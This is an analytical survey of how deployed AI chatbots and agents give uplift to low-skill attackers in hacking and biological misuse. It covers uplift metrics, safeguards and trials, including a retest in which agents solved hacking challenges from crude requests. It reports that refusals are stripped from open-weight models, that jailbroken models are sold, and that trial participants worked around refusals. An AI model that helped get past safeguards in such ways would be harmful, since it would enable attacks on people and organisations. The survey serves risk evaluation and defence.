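# Low-skill attackers and the misuse of deployed AI models

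## Unskilled attackers and what uplift means

AI models that anyone can use in a browser can write working software, explain laboratory methods and, given the right tools, carry out long computer tasks on their own. These abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Researchers, AI companies and governments have spent several years studying how much such models help people who want to do damage but do not know how. They want to know whether a person who cannot program, or who has never worked in a laboratory, can now do serious harm by making plain requests of a public model.

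Deployed models are those the public can use now, through an app, a programming interface or a download. A low-skill attacker is someone who wants to cause harm but lacks the training the act would normally need. Skill is relative to the act, so a chemist trying to break into a bank's network and a good programmer trying to grow a pathogen are both low-skill attackers.

Low skill, low motive and low resources are different things, though talk of "amateurs" tends to blend them. A gang with money but no programmers can hire one. A bored teenager may lack both the skill to attack and a reason to persist when something fails. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated the three when they had volunteers plan mock chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. A script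 supplied the motive by giving each volunteer a persona with a life history and a path to radicalisation. Resources were a fixed budget of $7,500 for a lone attacker and $75,000 for a nuclear smuggler. Only skill depended on the volunteers themselves. For most weapon types, they had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant science but not completed a degree in it.

Gupta and colleagues left out people with no training, reasoning that such people could not act on a model's instructions and would face barriers at every stage. This is plausible for laboratory chemistry, but it assumes part of what a trial could have tested. It also applies poorly to hacking, where software can now carry out much of the attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation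 RAND ran for the British government. The trial included novices alongside more technical participants, which allowed the researchers to look for skill-levelling, in which weaker performers gain more from AI than stronger ones.

Low-skill attackers are only part of the misuse problem, and possibly not the worst part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence on biological threats, distinguishes lone actors from organised groups, insiders and states. Lone actors gain information and troubleshooting help but still have to do the physical work. States start from a high level of capability, so they gain less in relative terms, but a modest improvement could matter more because they already have the specialists and equipment.

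### From script kiddies to the 2018 forecast

Computer security had to deal with unskilled attackers decades before chatbots. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, contrasts these skilled hackers with "script kiddies", who ran attack tools that other people had written. According to Know Your Meme's *Script Kiddie*, the term had appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack by December 1998. TechTarget's *script kiddie* reserves the term for people with no interest in how their tools work, as opposed to novices who try to learn.

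The way unskilled attackers got their tools is relevant to AI. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002), written at the internet's main centre for coordinating responses to attacks, includes a chart for 1980 to 2000 in which attacks grow more sophisticated while the average intruder knows less. (An earlier report from the centre's parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, included a chart with the same title.) Lipson attributed this to experts packaging their methods into scripts and toolkits that a novice could run with a mouse click. The chart's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" with no units, so it reflects expert judgement rather than measurement. The centre also counted incidents, which rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but the internet grew enormously over the same years and the count does not separate novices from experts.

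Lipson also described a cycle that starts when a skilled attacker finds a weakness and breaks into a few systems. Crude tools for exploiting it circulate, novices start using them, someone automates the tools, and incidents peak. Warnings and software fixes then reduce the number of incidents. In this cycle, novices arrive late and depend on other people's work, which gives defenders some time. RAND researchers think that dependence is ending. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out that script kiddies once could not exploit even a known weakness until a better programmer had written the code, whereas a current AI system can write and run that code on demand.

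In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the best-known early forecast of this change, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) looked about five years ahead. They predicted that, without adequate defences, AI would "expand the set of actors" capable of familiar attacks and increase the rate of attacks and the range of plausible targets. They reasoned that a trained AI system can often do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and that software and research findings spread easily, so more people could carry out attacks. Attackers could also use more computing power or more copies of a system to strike more often and target victims who were once not worth the effort. Their main example was spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. This takes skilled research and writing, and if AI did both, an attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

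In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed a scenario in which AI gives low-skill individuals attack capabilities that had previously required high skill. Their example was a self-aiming long-range rifle, which replaces one skill, marksmanship. A general-purpose model that answers questions in any field is a much broader substitute, and the public had nothing like it at the time. The report's general argument has held up better than its example, but it groups labour, intelligence and expertise together as requirements that AI reduces. This leaves unclear how much of the effect would come from newly capable amateurs and how much from existing criminals working faster.

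### Measuring uplift

Separating those effects requires measuring what the model adds for a given person. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the best tools available without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift in nearly the same way, as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

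Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses by leading organisations. A RAND paper used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI institute used it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used the word, meant the improvement of one model version over another. Readers who see "uplift" in a company's safety document should check whether the test involved any people.

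Researchers measure uplift by comparing the share of people who succeed at a task with ordinary tools to the share who succeed when they also have the model. They can state it as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. If 1 per cent succeed with web search and 4 per cent succeed with the model, uplift is three percentage points, or fourfold, and the model adds 30 successes per 1,000 people who try. If the model instead raises success from 40 per cent to 70 per cent on another task, the ratio is only 1.75, but the model adds 300 successes per 1,000. The first task looks more alarming by ratio, even though the model adds ten times as many successes on the second. Which measure matters depends on the harm. An uplift of three points may be intolerable if a single success could kill thousands of people, while thirty points may be tolerable for petty vandalism.

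The ratio becomes infinite when nobody can do the task unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues, who prefer the ratio as the main measure, propose treating an infinite value as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In principle this case matters most for low-skill attackers, but a trial rarely establishes that the true unaided success rate is zero. If none of 20 people in a comparison group succeed, the real rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval), and one lucky success would make the ratio finite.

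Trials also need more participants when the baseline success rate is low. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 10 to 50 per cent takes about 28 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 1 to 5 per cent, also a fivefold increase, takes about 470. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" on a hard task may therefore have had little chance of detecting any.

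Ratios also seem harder to compare across studies than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest. They count it as an advantage that a ratio has no units, so that researchers can compare accuracy, speed and quality scores. But doubling an expert's score for a written plan is not the same as doubling the number of people who could carry the plan out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing written tests with laboratory work for a similar reason.

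### What the model is compared with

The baseline is the condition without AI, and it usually means internet access only. Comparing the model with no resources at all would credit it with information a person could have found in a library. For example, a volunteer asked to produce a working attack on an old web server, first with no resources and then with a chatbot, could show enormous uplift even if a web search would have turned up the same instructions. The policy question is what the model adds to search engines, textbooks and prewritten hacking tools, which exist either way.

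Building a clean baseline has become difficult. In the laboratory trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers gave participants laptops and phones and used firewalls to block the comparison group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries that now appear above search results. That group could read discussion forums but could not post in them or message anyone for help. These rules isolate the effect of the model, but no real attacker uses such a restricted internet any more, since real attackers get AI summaries without asking and can put questions to strangers.

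Whether older AI belongs in the baseline is more contentious. Meta's safety framework, as quoted by Gupta and colleagues, compares a new model with "textbooks, internet, existing AI". This makes sense for a single release decision, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. But it can hide a cumulative increase. If each of five successive models multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 relative to the one before, no single release adds much, but people using the fifth are 3.7 times as likely to succeed as they would be without AI.

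### Advice, action and safeguards

A chatbot answers in text, and the user has to understand the answer, carry it out and notice when something has gone wrong. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools itself, over many steps. The difference is large for a low-skill attacker because an attack chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to causing damage, fails if any step fails. With a chatbot, every step depends on the attacker, who is the least skilled part of the system. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that even on written biology tasks, novices with models often did worse than the models alone. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want every uplift study to include a condition in which the AI works by itself.

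An attacker who uses an AI agent can partly substitute money for skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested agents on simulated network attacks for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and found that they got further when allowed more computing, a gain "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". So far this applies mainly to attacks on computers, because an agent can enter commands on a network itself, while a person still has to do laboratory work by hand.

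Standing between the attacker and the model are safeguards, a term that covers any measure that stops or limits misuse. They come in several kinds:

- A refusal is the model's own declining to do what the user asked.
- A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones.
- Identity checks and restricted access keep the most capable systems for users whom the company has approved.
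- Monitoring lets a company spot suspicious use and ban the account.

These safeguards all work best when the model runs on the company's computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, then run the model privately and alter it, including to remove its refusals. Altering it may take expertise, but one person can do it and share the result, as experts once shared toolkits with script kiddies. Schneier on Security argues that guardrails will therefore fail in the long run, and that smaller open models are already "just as good" as the leading companies' systems.

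The evidence on the second point is less favourable. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was roughly level on cyber tasks with a closed model released five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the gap was wider in simulated attacks on whole networks. A safeguard on a leading model therefore delays attackers by months for some tasks, and probably longer for complete attacks. Defenders can use that time, but it is much less protection than a permanent barrier.

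### Why the kinds of evidence differ

Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers attack a real hospital or release a real pathogen. They have to study stand-ins or study real misuse without a comparison group, and they learn different things from each. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems, without measuring what people can do with it. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often an ordinary user would reach it or manage to use the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* limits causal claims about people to trials that randomly assign them to work with or without AI.

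Even a good trial measures volunteers on a safe task for a limited time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, predicts that most participants in such work will be college students who are already motivated and familiar with AI, and who may not resemble would-be poisoners. Companies' records of banned accounts include people with real intent, but only those the company caught, and the records usually don't show what happened after the conversation ended. A documented attack proves that harm occurred, but not whether the attacker would have managed it with a search engine. Crime statistics combine skilled and unskilled attackers, with and without AI, so a rise in the total cannot by itself show which group caused it.

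## Why a shortage of skill might limit misuse

The worry about low-skill attackers assumes that, before AI, the ability and the desire to do great harm were rarely found in the same person. If so, the difficulty of learning virology or network intrusion has protected the public, though nobody designed it to. AI could weaken this protection by giving people with a motive an ability they would never have acquired themselves.

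In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument mainly about biology. He thinks ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't make a pathogen. Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, are rare. Amodei fears that a model could coach an average person through weeks or months of technical work, much as a support line helps someone fix a computer. The loner would then be as capable as a virologist but would lack a virologist's reasons to hold back.

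Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), gives a different reason for the same pattern. He writes that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them, as script kiddies showed. He thinks murderous doctors are rare because long training also teaches a moral code. A commenter on the essay suggested that training instead works as a filter, because supervisors fail students who seem dangerous and people with poor impulse control drop out. The difference matters for AI because anyone who skips training is a potential danger if its main effect is to teach ethics. If training mainly screens out the impatient, many of the people it excluded will also give up on an AI-guided project that takes six months.

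Neither essay offers data on how motive varies with training, and some evidence seems to point the other way, since many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if successful attacks require ability, the people who succeed will be able, however many less able people share their aims. This point about selection is fair but hard to check, because people who never try leave no record. Another commenter on Schneier's essay objected that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way. Very few people kill, which suggests that motive is scarce too. Amodei could answer that simple methods kill a few people at a time, and that he is worried about a method that could kill millions.

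### Expected attacks

A simple formula separates the parts of the argument:

*expected successful attacks = people with motive × share who try × chance of success*

The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | People with motive | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, without AI | 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| Unskilled, with AI | 10,000 | 3% | 10% | 30 |
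| Experts, without AI | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Experts, with AI | 200 | 10% | 60% | 12 |

The number of successful attacks rises from 12 to 42, and the share carried out by unskilled attackers rises from a sixth to about 70 per cent. Unskilled attackers would have succeeded 10 times if AI had raised only their chance of success, and 6 times if it had raised only the share of them who try.

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the most room to rise can change it most. Experts who already succeed half the time can at most double their success rate, while novices who succeed 2 per cent of the time could in principle improve fiftyfold. The share of people who try also has a lot of room to rise, and nobody has measured it. If the share for the unskilled is a tenth of the figures in the table, or 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.3 per cent with it, their successes rise from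 0.2 to 3. Experts then remain the larger threat even after AI has made novices five times as likely to succeed.

People are more willing to attempt something they expect to work, so an AI model that raises the chance of success probably also raises the share of people who try.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through a fuller version of this formula for one threat, a lone attacker trying to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He multiplied six quantities:

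- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- their chance of making the virus in a laboratory
- their chance of getting past practical obstacles such as detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

He then supposed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. The number of people able to make such a virus rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic rose about sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. The probability rose less because, on his estimates, most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

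That assumption seems to conflict with Amodei's. Righetti's central estimate is that 3 in 10 million biology PhDs would attempt an attack in a given year, against 3 in 100 million other science graduates, because biologists know the option exists and have better odds of succeeding. The two views are compatible if Amodei means the wish to kill and Righetti means actual attempts, which also depend on opportunity. But in that case, the present rate of attempts by unskilled people is a poor guide to what they would do with better odds. Righetti guesses that the rate for science graduates would double in his AI scenario.

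He rates the evidence as strong on the number of people with suitable education and money, but weak on laboratory success and the share who try. Trials can improve the estimate of laboratory success, but he expects the share who try to be harder to measure. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, yet some specialists he consulted believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, about 30 times the rate of public incidents. His 90 per cent range for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent, and 0.15 per cent is also his central estimate for a world without such AI.

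Righetti models only lone attackers, and treats states and anthrax as separate problems. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. Both complain that the field concentrates on lone terrorists using viruses and neglects states and terrorist groups. Settling that dispute with the formula would require estimating its inputs for states and terrorist groups too.

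*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated losses from hacking in nine scenarios by multiplying the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per success. With the best AI of October 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. Across the scenarios, though, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

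These results deserve less weight than their precision suggests. For eight of the scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model playing five imaginary experts. Nine human experts estimated the remaining scenario, ransomware against small firms, and expected a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues also found little data on how many attackers there are or how often they try, because criminals do not publish this information.

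### Why one hard step can stop an attack

An attack succeeds only if every step works, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If there are five steps and each succeeds half the time, the overall chance is about 3 per cent. Raising one step to 90 per cent with AI still leaves it under 6 per cent, but raising all five to 90 per cent brings it to 59 per cent, about 19 times the original. A chatbot that writes excellent phishing emails may therefore make little difference to someone who can't carry out the other steps, while an agent that is only competent, but at every step, could make a large one.

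The steps of an attack are rarely equally hard. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of four steps and a 1 per cent chance of completing a fifth, the attack succeeds about 0.7 per cent of the time. Perfect help with the four easy steps would raise this to only 1 per cent, while raising the hard step to 50 per cent would bring it to 33 per cent. This is a reason for caution about trials of early steps, because the hardest step may come later. Sperisen and colleagues found that 2026 agents could solve hacking challenges that most novices using 2025 chatbots had failed, but those challenges cover only part of what a criminal has to do.

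Attacks with many steps favour strong attackers, because a small disadvantage at each step compounds. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, showed this with a model of biological risk in which weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. In the model, the likely perpetrator is still a powerful actor, but this quickly reverses as the number of steps falls. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 novices each succeed at any given step 20 per cent of the time, and 10 experts 90 per cent of the time. If an attack takes five steps, the novices can expect 0.3 successes between them and the experts about 6. If it takes two steps, the novices can expect 40 and the experts about 8. An AI agent that reliably handles three of the five steps has much the same effect as removing them.

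Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, bases an objection on this finding. He argues that for a new, self-spreading biological agent, by far the hardest step is finding out whether it will spread in the real world. How an organism spreads depends mostly on its surroundings, so nobody can calculate it from the design, and testing it is slow and expensive. In his view, AI doesn't help much because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data. He concludes that only well-resourced actors could build such a weapon.

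The argument is good for novel agents, though Montague did not measure the difficulty, which he judges to be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times that of earlier steps. It is weaker for the threat in Righetti's model, where the attacker copies a known virus. Montague replies that doctors and governments already understand known diseases and can respond faster. That would reduce the damage, but it wouldn't stop a novice from trying. His original argument does not apply to hacking, where an attacker can test a program against a real system in seconds.

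Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also mislead, because it treats the steps as unrelated. Someone who has completed three difficult steps is probably more capable than average and more likely to manage the fourth. Suppose one novice in ten succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and the other nine about 46 per cent of the time. The average is still 50 per cent per step, but the group's success rate over five steps is nearly 8 per cent, more than double the roughly 3 per cent that multiplying the averages gives. Murray and colleagues dealt with this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the one before.

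Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance per target has about an 80 per cent chance of at least one success across 50 independent targets. Each attempt may take months in biology, but a hacking attempt can be very cheap. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes a case that the consultancy NorForge uncovered, in which criminals gave an AI agent instructions about as crude as telling it to go and find credit cards. The agent failed about 90 per cent of the time, but the criminals could tolerate that because each target cost only $4.17 and each successful break-in roughly $50.

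### More targets than attackers

Sanabria argues that easy targets are plentiful and attackers are in short supply. If easy targets were scarce, new attackers would compete for the same few badly defended companies, and the number of victims would not rise in proportion to the number of attackers. His main example is the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords against private code repositories, and it found more than 100,000 working credentials. The criminals ranked the organisations they could now access by the popularity of their websites, and Uber came first. They had used only one other set of credentials by the time they were arrested, and Sanabria estimates that 99.997 per cent of the working credentials went unused.

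This is a single case described by one writer. Many of the 100,000 credentials would have opened accounts with nothing valuable in them, and the criminals had started with the ones that looked best. Still, even if only one in a hundred was worth using, about 1,000 were left over, so the attackers were limited by the time they had before the arrest.

The case also shows that a shortage of attackers is partly a shortage of labour. The two men got the skill they needed from the programmer. An AI agent would have helped them most by working through the list, and that kind of help would make both novices and professional gangs more productive. Sanabria says that when he first wrote about AI and the criminal skills gap in 2023, he was more worried about professionals than script kiddies, and that both now seem to be benefiting.

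Even with a surplus of targets, each extra attacker may do less damage than the last. A commenter on Schneier's essay argues that a defence that stops one script kiddie will stop them all. If thousands of novices use the same model, they may find the same flaws and fail at the same barriers, so an organisation could stop most of them at once by fixing basic mistakes. The newcomers would then all go after the organisations that hadn't fixed theirs.

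### Hands, patience, money and arrest

The oldest objection to alarm about misuse is that text cannot convey hands-on skill. Righetti found experts sharply divided. Some said even a trained biologist would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own field, and that new students need months to carry out procedures under supervision. Others said much of the evidence for such "tacit" knowledge comes from weapons programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. Talent also varies, so a few novices may learn in weeks what takes most people years. Laboratory trials with novices can test the objection directly. It is much weaker for hacking, where an AI agent can run the commands itself.

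A lack of patience may be as large a barrier as a lack of skill. Righetti estimates, from studies of past plots and a survey of experts, that 32 per cent of would-be attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for three months, 16 per cent for six and 8 per cent for a year. The surveyed experts expected most successes among science graduates to come from those willing to work for at least a year. An AI model that helps only persistent people would therefore add few attackers. Righetti thinks a model would have a large effect only if it got novices through the work in three to six months.

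Amodei calls a version of this the best objection he knows. Disturbed people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may not find disease appealing as a weapon, since it can infect the attacker and doesn't suit military fantasies. He adds that methods of murder seem to follow fashion, since serial killings gave way to mass shootings without any change in technology to explain it. But he thinks this is "very flimsy protection", because fashions change and some ideological terrorists will work for years. He would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes possible. His case depends on multiplying a tiny annual probability by millions of people and several years, so it is very sensitive to the share who try.

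Attackers who want money face another problem, since breaking into a network earns nothing by itself. They have to find something valuable, sell it or extort a payment, and then hide the proceeds. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes someone who broke in many times with AI agents, but the number of breaches doesn't show how many earned money. AI can also help with the later steps. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a single hacker who used agents for most of a ransomware operation, including the negotiation with the victim. Attackers who want to destroy data or humiliate a person don't need to make money, so they have fewer steps to complete.

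The risk of arrest should deter some people, and novices are careless. NorForge could watch the criminals in Sanabria's account only because they had left their own control panel open to the internet. Lone terrorists are often careless too. Studies that Righetti collects found that 26 per cent revealed specific plans and 76 per cent leaked something. But another study he collects found that lone actors went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparations and arrest, although some may have done little in that time. Arrest also deters only people who expect it and care about it, so it probably deters a thief more than someone planning to die in the attack.

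### Skill for hire

The programmer in the Uber case points to crime-as-a-service as another possible cause of any rise in attacks by unskilled people. Specialists have long sold or leased malicious software, stolen passwords and their own labour to customers who may know almost nothing about computers. Such a rise may come from these services getting cheaper or better, rather than from public access to AI models. Trials comparing AI with web search alone may also overstate what AI adds for a criminal who could have paid a human specialist.

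Hiring a specialist has drawbacks that using a model does not. A specialist wants to be paid, may cheat the customer or inform on them, and can refuse a job that seems too dangerous or cruel. A teenager with a grudge and no money is unlikely to be able to hire one. The argument that attackers can hire the skill they lack also seems far weaker for biological weapons, where a buyer would have to find a virologist willing to take part in mass murder.

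It is becoming harder to tell whether a novice's attack succeeded because of AI or because of help from other criminals. According to Axios, underground markets now sell AI-powered hacking services, custom models and "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards someone has already bypassed. A novice who rents one is using both AI and another criminal's skill. Axios also reports that hackers are adding AI to their existing routines more than automating whole attacks, which sounds more like established criminals getting faster than like newcomers arriving. To attribute a particular attack to AI, an investigator would need to know what the attacker could do beforehand and what help they could have afforded to buy.

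## Hacking trials with novices and with AI agents

In a trial, researchers can know both of these things, because they record people's skill beforehand and decide what help each person gets. In RAND's trial for AISI, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave practice attacks to 157 people in several skill tiers, from novices to technical users. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. According to Sperisen and colleagues, who later reused the same tasks, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots.

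The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, practice hacking exercises in which people prove success by retrieving a hidden string. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Together, they formed three complete attack chains of increasing difficulty.

Aguirre and colleagues mostly found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing a chain, in any skill tier. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. If the pattern is real, AI narrowed the skill gap on that chain, but they call the evidence for this limited.

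The results on the harder chains rule out a large effect. The chatbots of 2025 did not enable most novices to complete a difficult attack in a day's work. But a trial of this size could easily have missed a small effect.

The easiest chain is more informative, but splitting 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves small groups. Suppose that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that 38 per cent of the first group finished and 20 per cent of the second. These group sizes and completion rates are invented, but the 18-point difference is not. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38, a range that includes both no effect and a near tripling of the success rate. The trial would need about 96 novices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 18 points.

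Showing that novices gain more than technical people do requires a much bigger trial. If AI raised the technical participants' completion rate from 60 to 65 per cent, detecting the 13-point difference between the two gains would take about 400 people in each of four groups, or 1,600 in all.

Task difficulty could also explain part of the difference. Technical participants who could already finish the easiest chain had no room to improve on it, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains. A chain of medium difficulty would have been a better test.

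Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these results weren't statistically significant either. They also cover only the people who finished, which loses some of the benefit of random assignment. If AI helped some weak novices finish who would otherwise have failed, the finishers with AI were a weaker group on average than the finishers without it, and 2.2 would understate how much AI speeds up a given novice. But when few people finish, one or two unusually quick ones can also produce a ratio like this by chance.

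### Help with getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would apply throughout the attack. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. A person who has never used a command line may give up before reaching any security problem, and a chatbot is good at getting people past that point.

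If AI makes the first hour of hacking less discouraging, that could matter more outside a trial than inside one, because it could raise the share of people who try. RAND's trial couldn't measure this, since everyone in it had already agreed to spend hours on hacking challenges. Aguirre and colleagues advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and advise other companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

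*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of hacking education, reached a similar conclusion. It followed novices as they learned capture-the-flag exercises with an AI agent, and concluded that the agent made it easier to begin, mainly by giving them structure and a sense of where they were in the task.

The definition of a novice affects how much of this a trial can detect. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested its Llama 3 405B model on 62 of its own employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. The other 31 counted as novices, but they were technical staff, and Meta accepted only volunteers who were familiar with a Linux terminal, so they had already done much of the onboarding. Meta also gave everyone an hour with a search engine, then an hour with the search engine and the model, so any improvement in the second hour could have come from the model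 or from practice. RAND avoids that problem by assigning participants to groups at random.

RAND may have underestimated what the models could do, because half of the participants with AI ran into refusals and lost time getting around them.

### A trial with smaller tasks

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight tasks that novices had a reasonable chance of completing. Each was something a script kiddie might realistically attempt with few resources. They divided each task into smaller steps that experts had checked were feasible. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, either with code generated by mid-2025 models or with the internet only.

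The novices with AI-generated code completed 0.88 more steps on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but the true benefit could be anywhere from small to fairly large. Counting steps makes a trial more sensitive than counting completed attacks, because it gives credit for partial progress. However, a novice who completes four steps out of five scores well in a trial even though the same attack would fail in real life.

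Che and colleagues also estimated the effect for each task separately and combined the eight estimates. The combined estimate was a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. The interval was 46 to 72 per cent, which includes 50. The group with the code did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

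They attribute the inconclusive result to having only eight tasks. That is probably right, but it is also a reason not to rely too much on the 0.88. The 101 attempts came from only 38 people, so they contain less information than attempts by 101 different people would. Eight tasks are also a small sample from which to predict how much AI would help with another task.

The evidence of skill-levelling is clearer here than in RAND's trial. Among participants who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. For example, if weak participants completed two steps unaided and the best completed five, the gap would shrink from three steps to about 1.6.

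Some of this could be a statistical artefact. Some people who score badly on one attempt were merely unlucky, and they tend to do better next time whatever help they get. If the ranking came from the unassisted attempts, this would make AI appear to narrow the skill gap more than it does. The top performers may also have had few steps left to gain. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole 47 per cent, but the true figure could be much lower.

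### Different verdicts, same direction

AI's effect could have been the same in both trials, even though only one found a statistically significant uplift. Significance depends on a trial's size and what it measures, as well as on whether AI helps. If AI had exactly the same effect in two trials, and each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, then half the time one would report a significant result and the other would not.

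Novices did better with AI on RAND's easiest chain and on the tasks that Che and colleagues set, and the weaker participants seemed to gain more. In both trials, novices with AI got further into an attack but still failed at the hard ones.

The fact that both trials found a positive effect is fairly weak evidence by itself, because that would happen a quarter of the time if AI had no effect. The significant result for step count strengthens the evidence. It therefore seems considerably more likely that the chatbots of 2025 helped novices modestly than that they didn't help at all, and a dramatic benefit seems unlikely.

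### The same challenges with an agent

That conclusion was soon out of date. In June 2026, a month after RAND's trial report, Sperisen and colleagues reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. They used two publicly available models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost nobody had solved in eight hours, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge into their requests and otherwise only supervised a little when a process got stuck.

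The main change with agents is that a person no longer carries out the steps. Novices in the 2025 trial had to enter the commands themselves and describe any error well enough for the chatbot to diagnose it. An attacker using an agent only has to install the program, say what they want and restart it if it hangs. Sperisen and colleagues think installation may still put off some non-technical people, but they point out that a chatbot can help with that too. The chatbots in the trial were best at this sort of onboarding help.

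The models in the retest were newer and also worked as agents. RAND did not give novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot or run Opus 4.1 as an agent, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from each change. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. About six months separated the best models in the trial from those in the retest, and at that rate the tasks would have become roughly two and a half times as long. That is a large gain, but going from almost universal failure to complete success probably also required letting the models work as agents.

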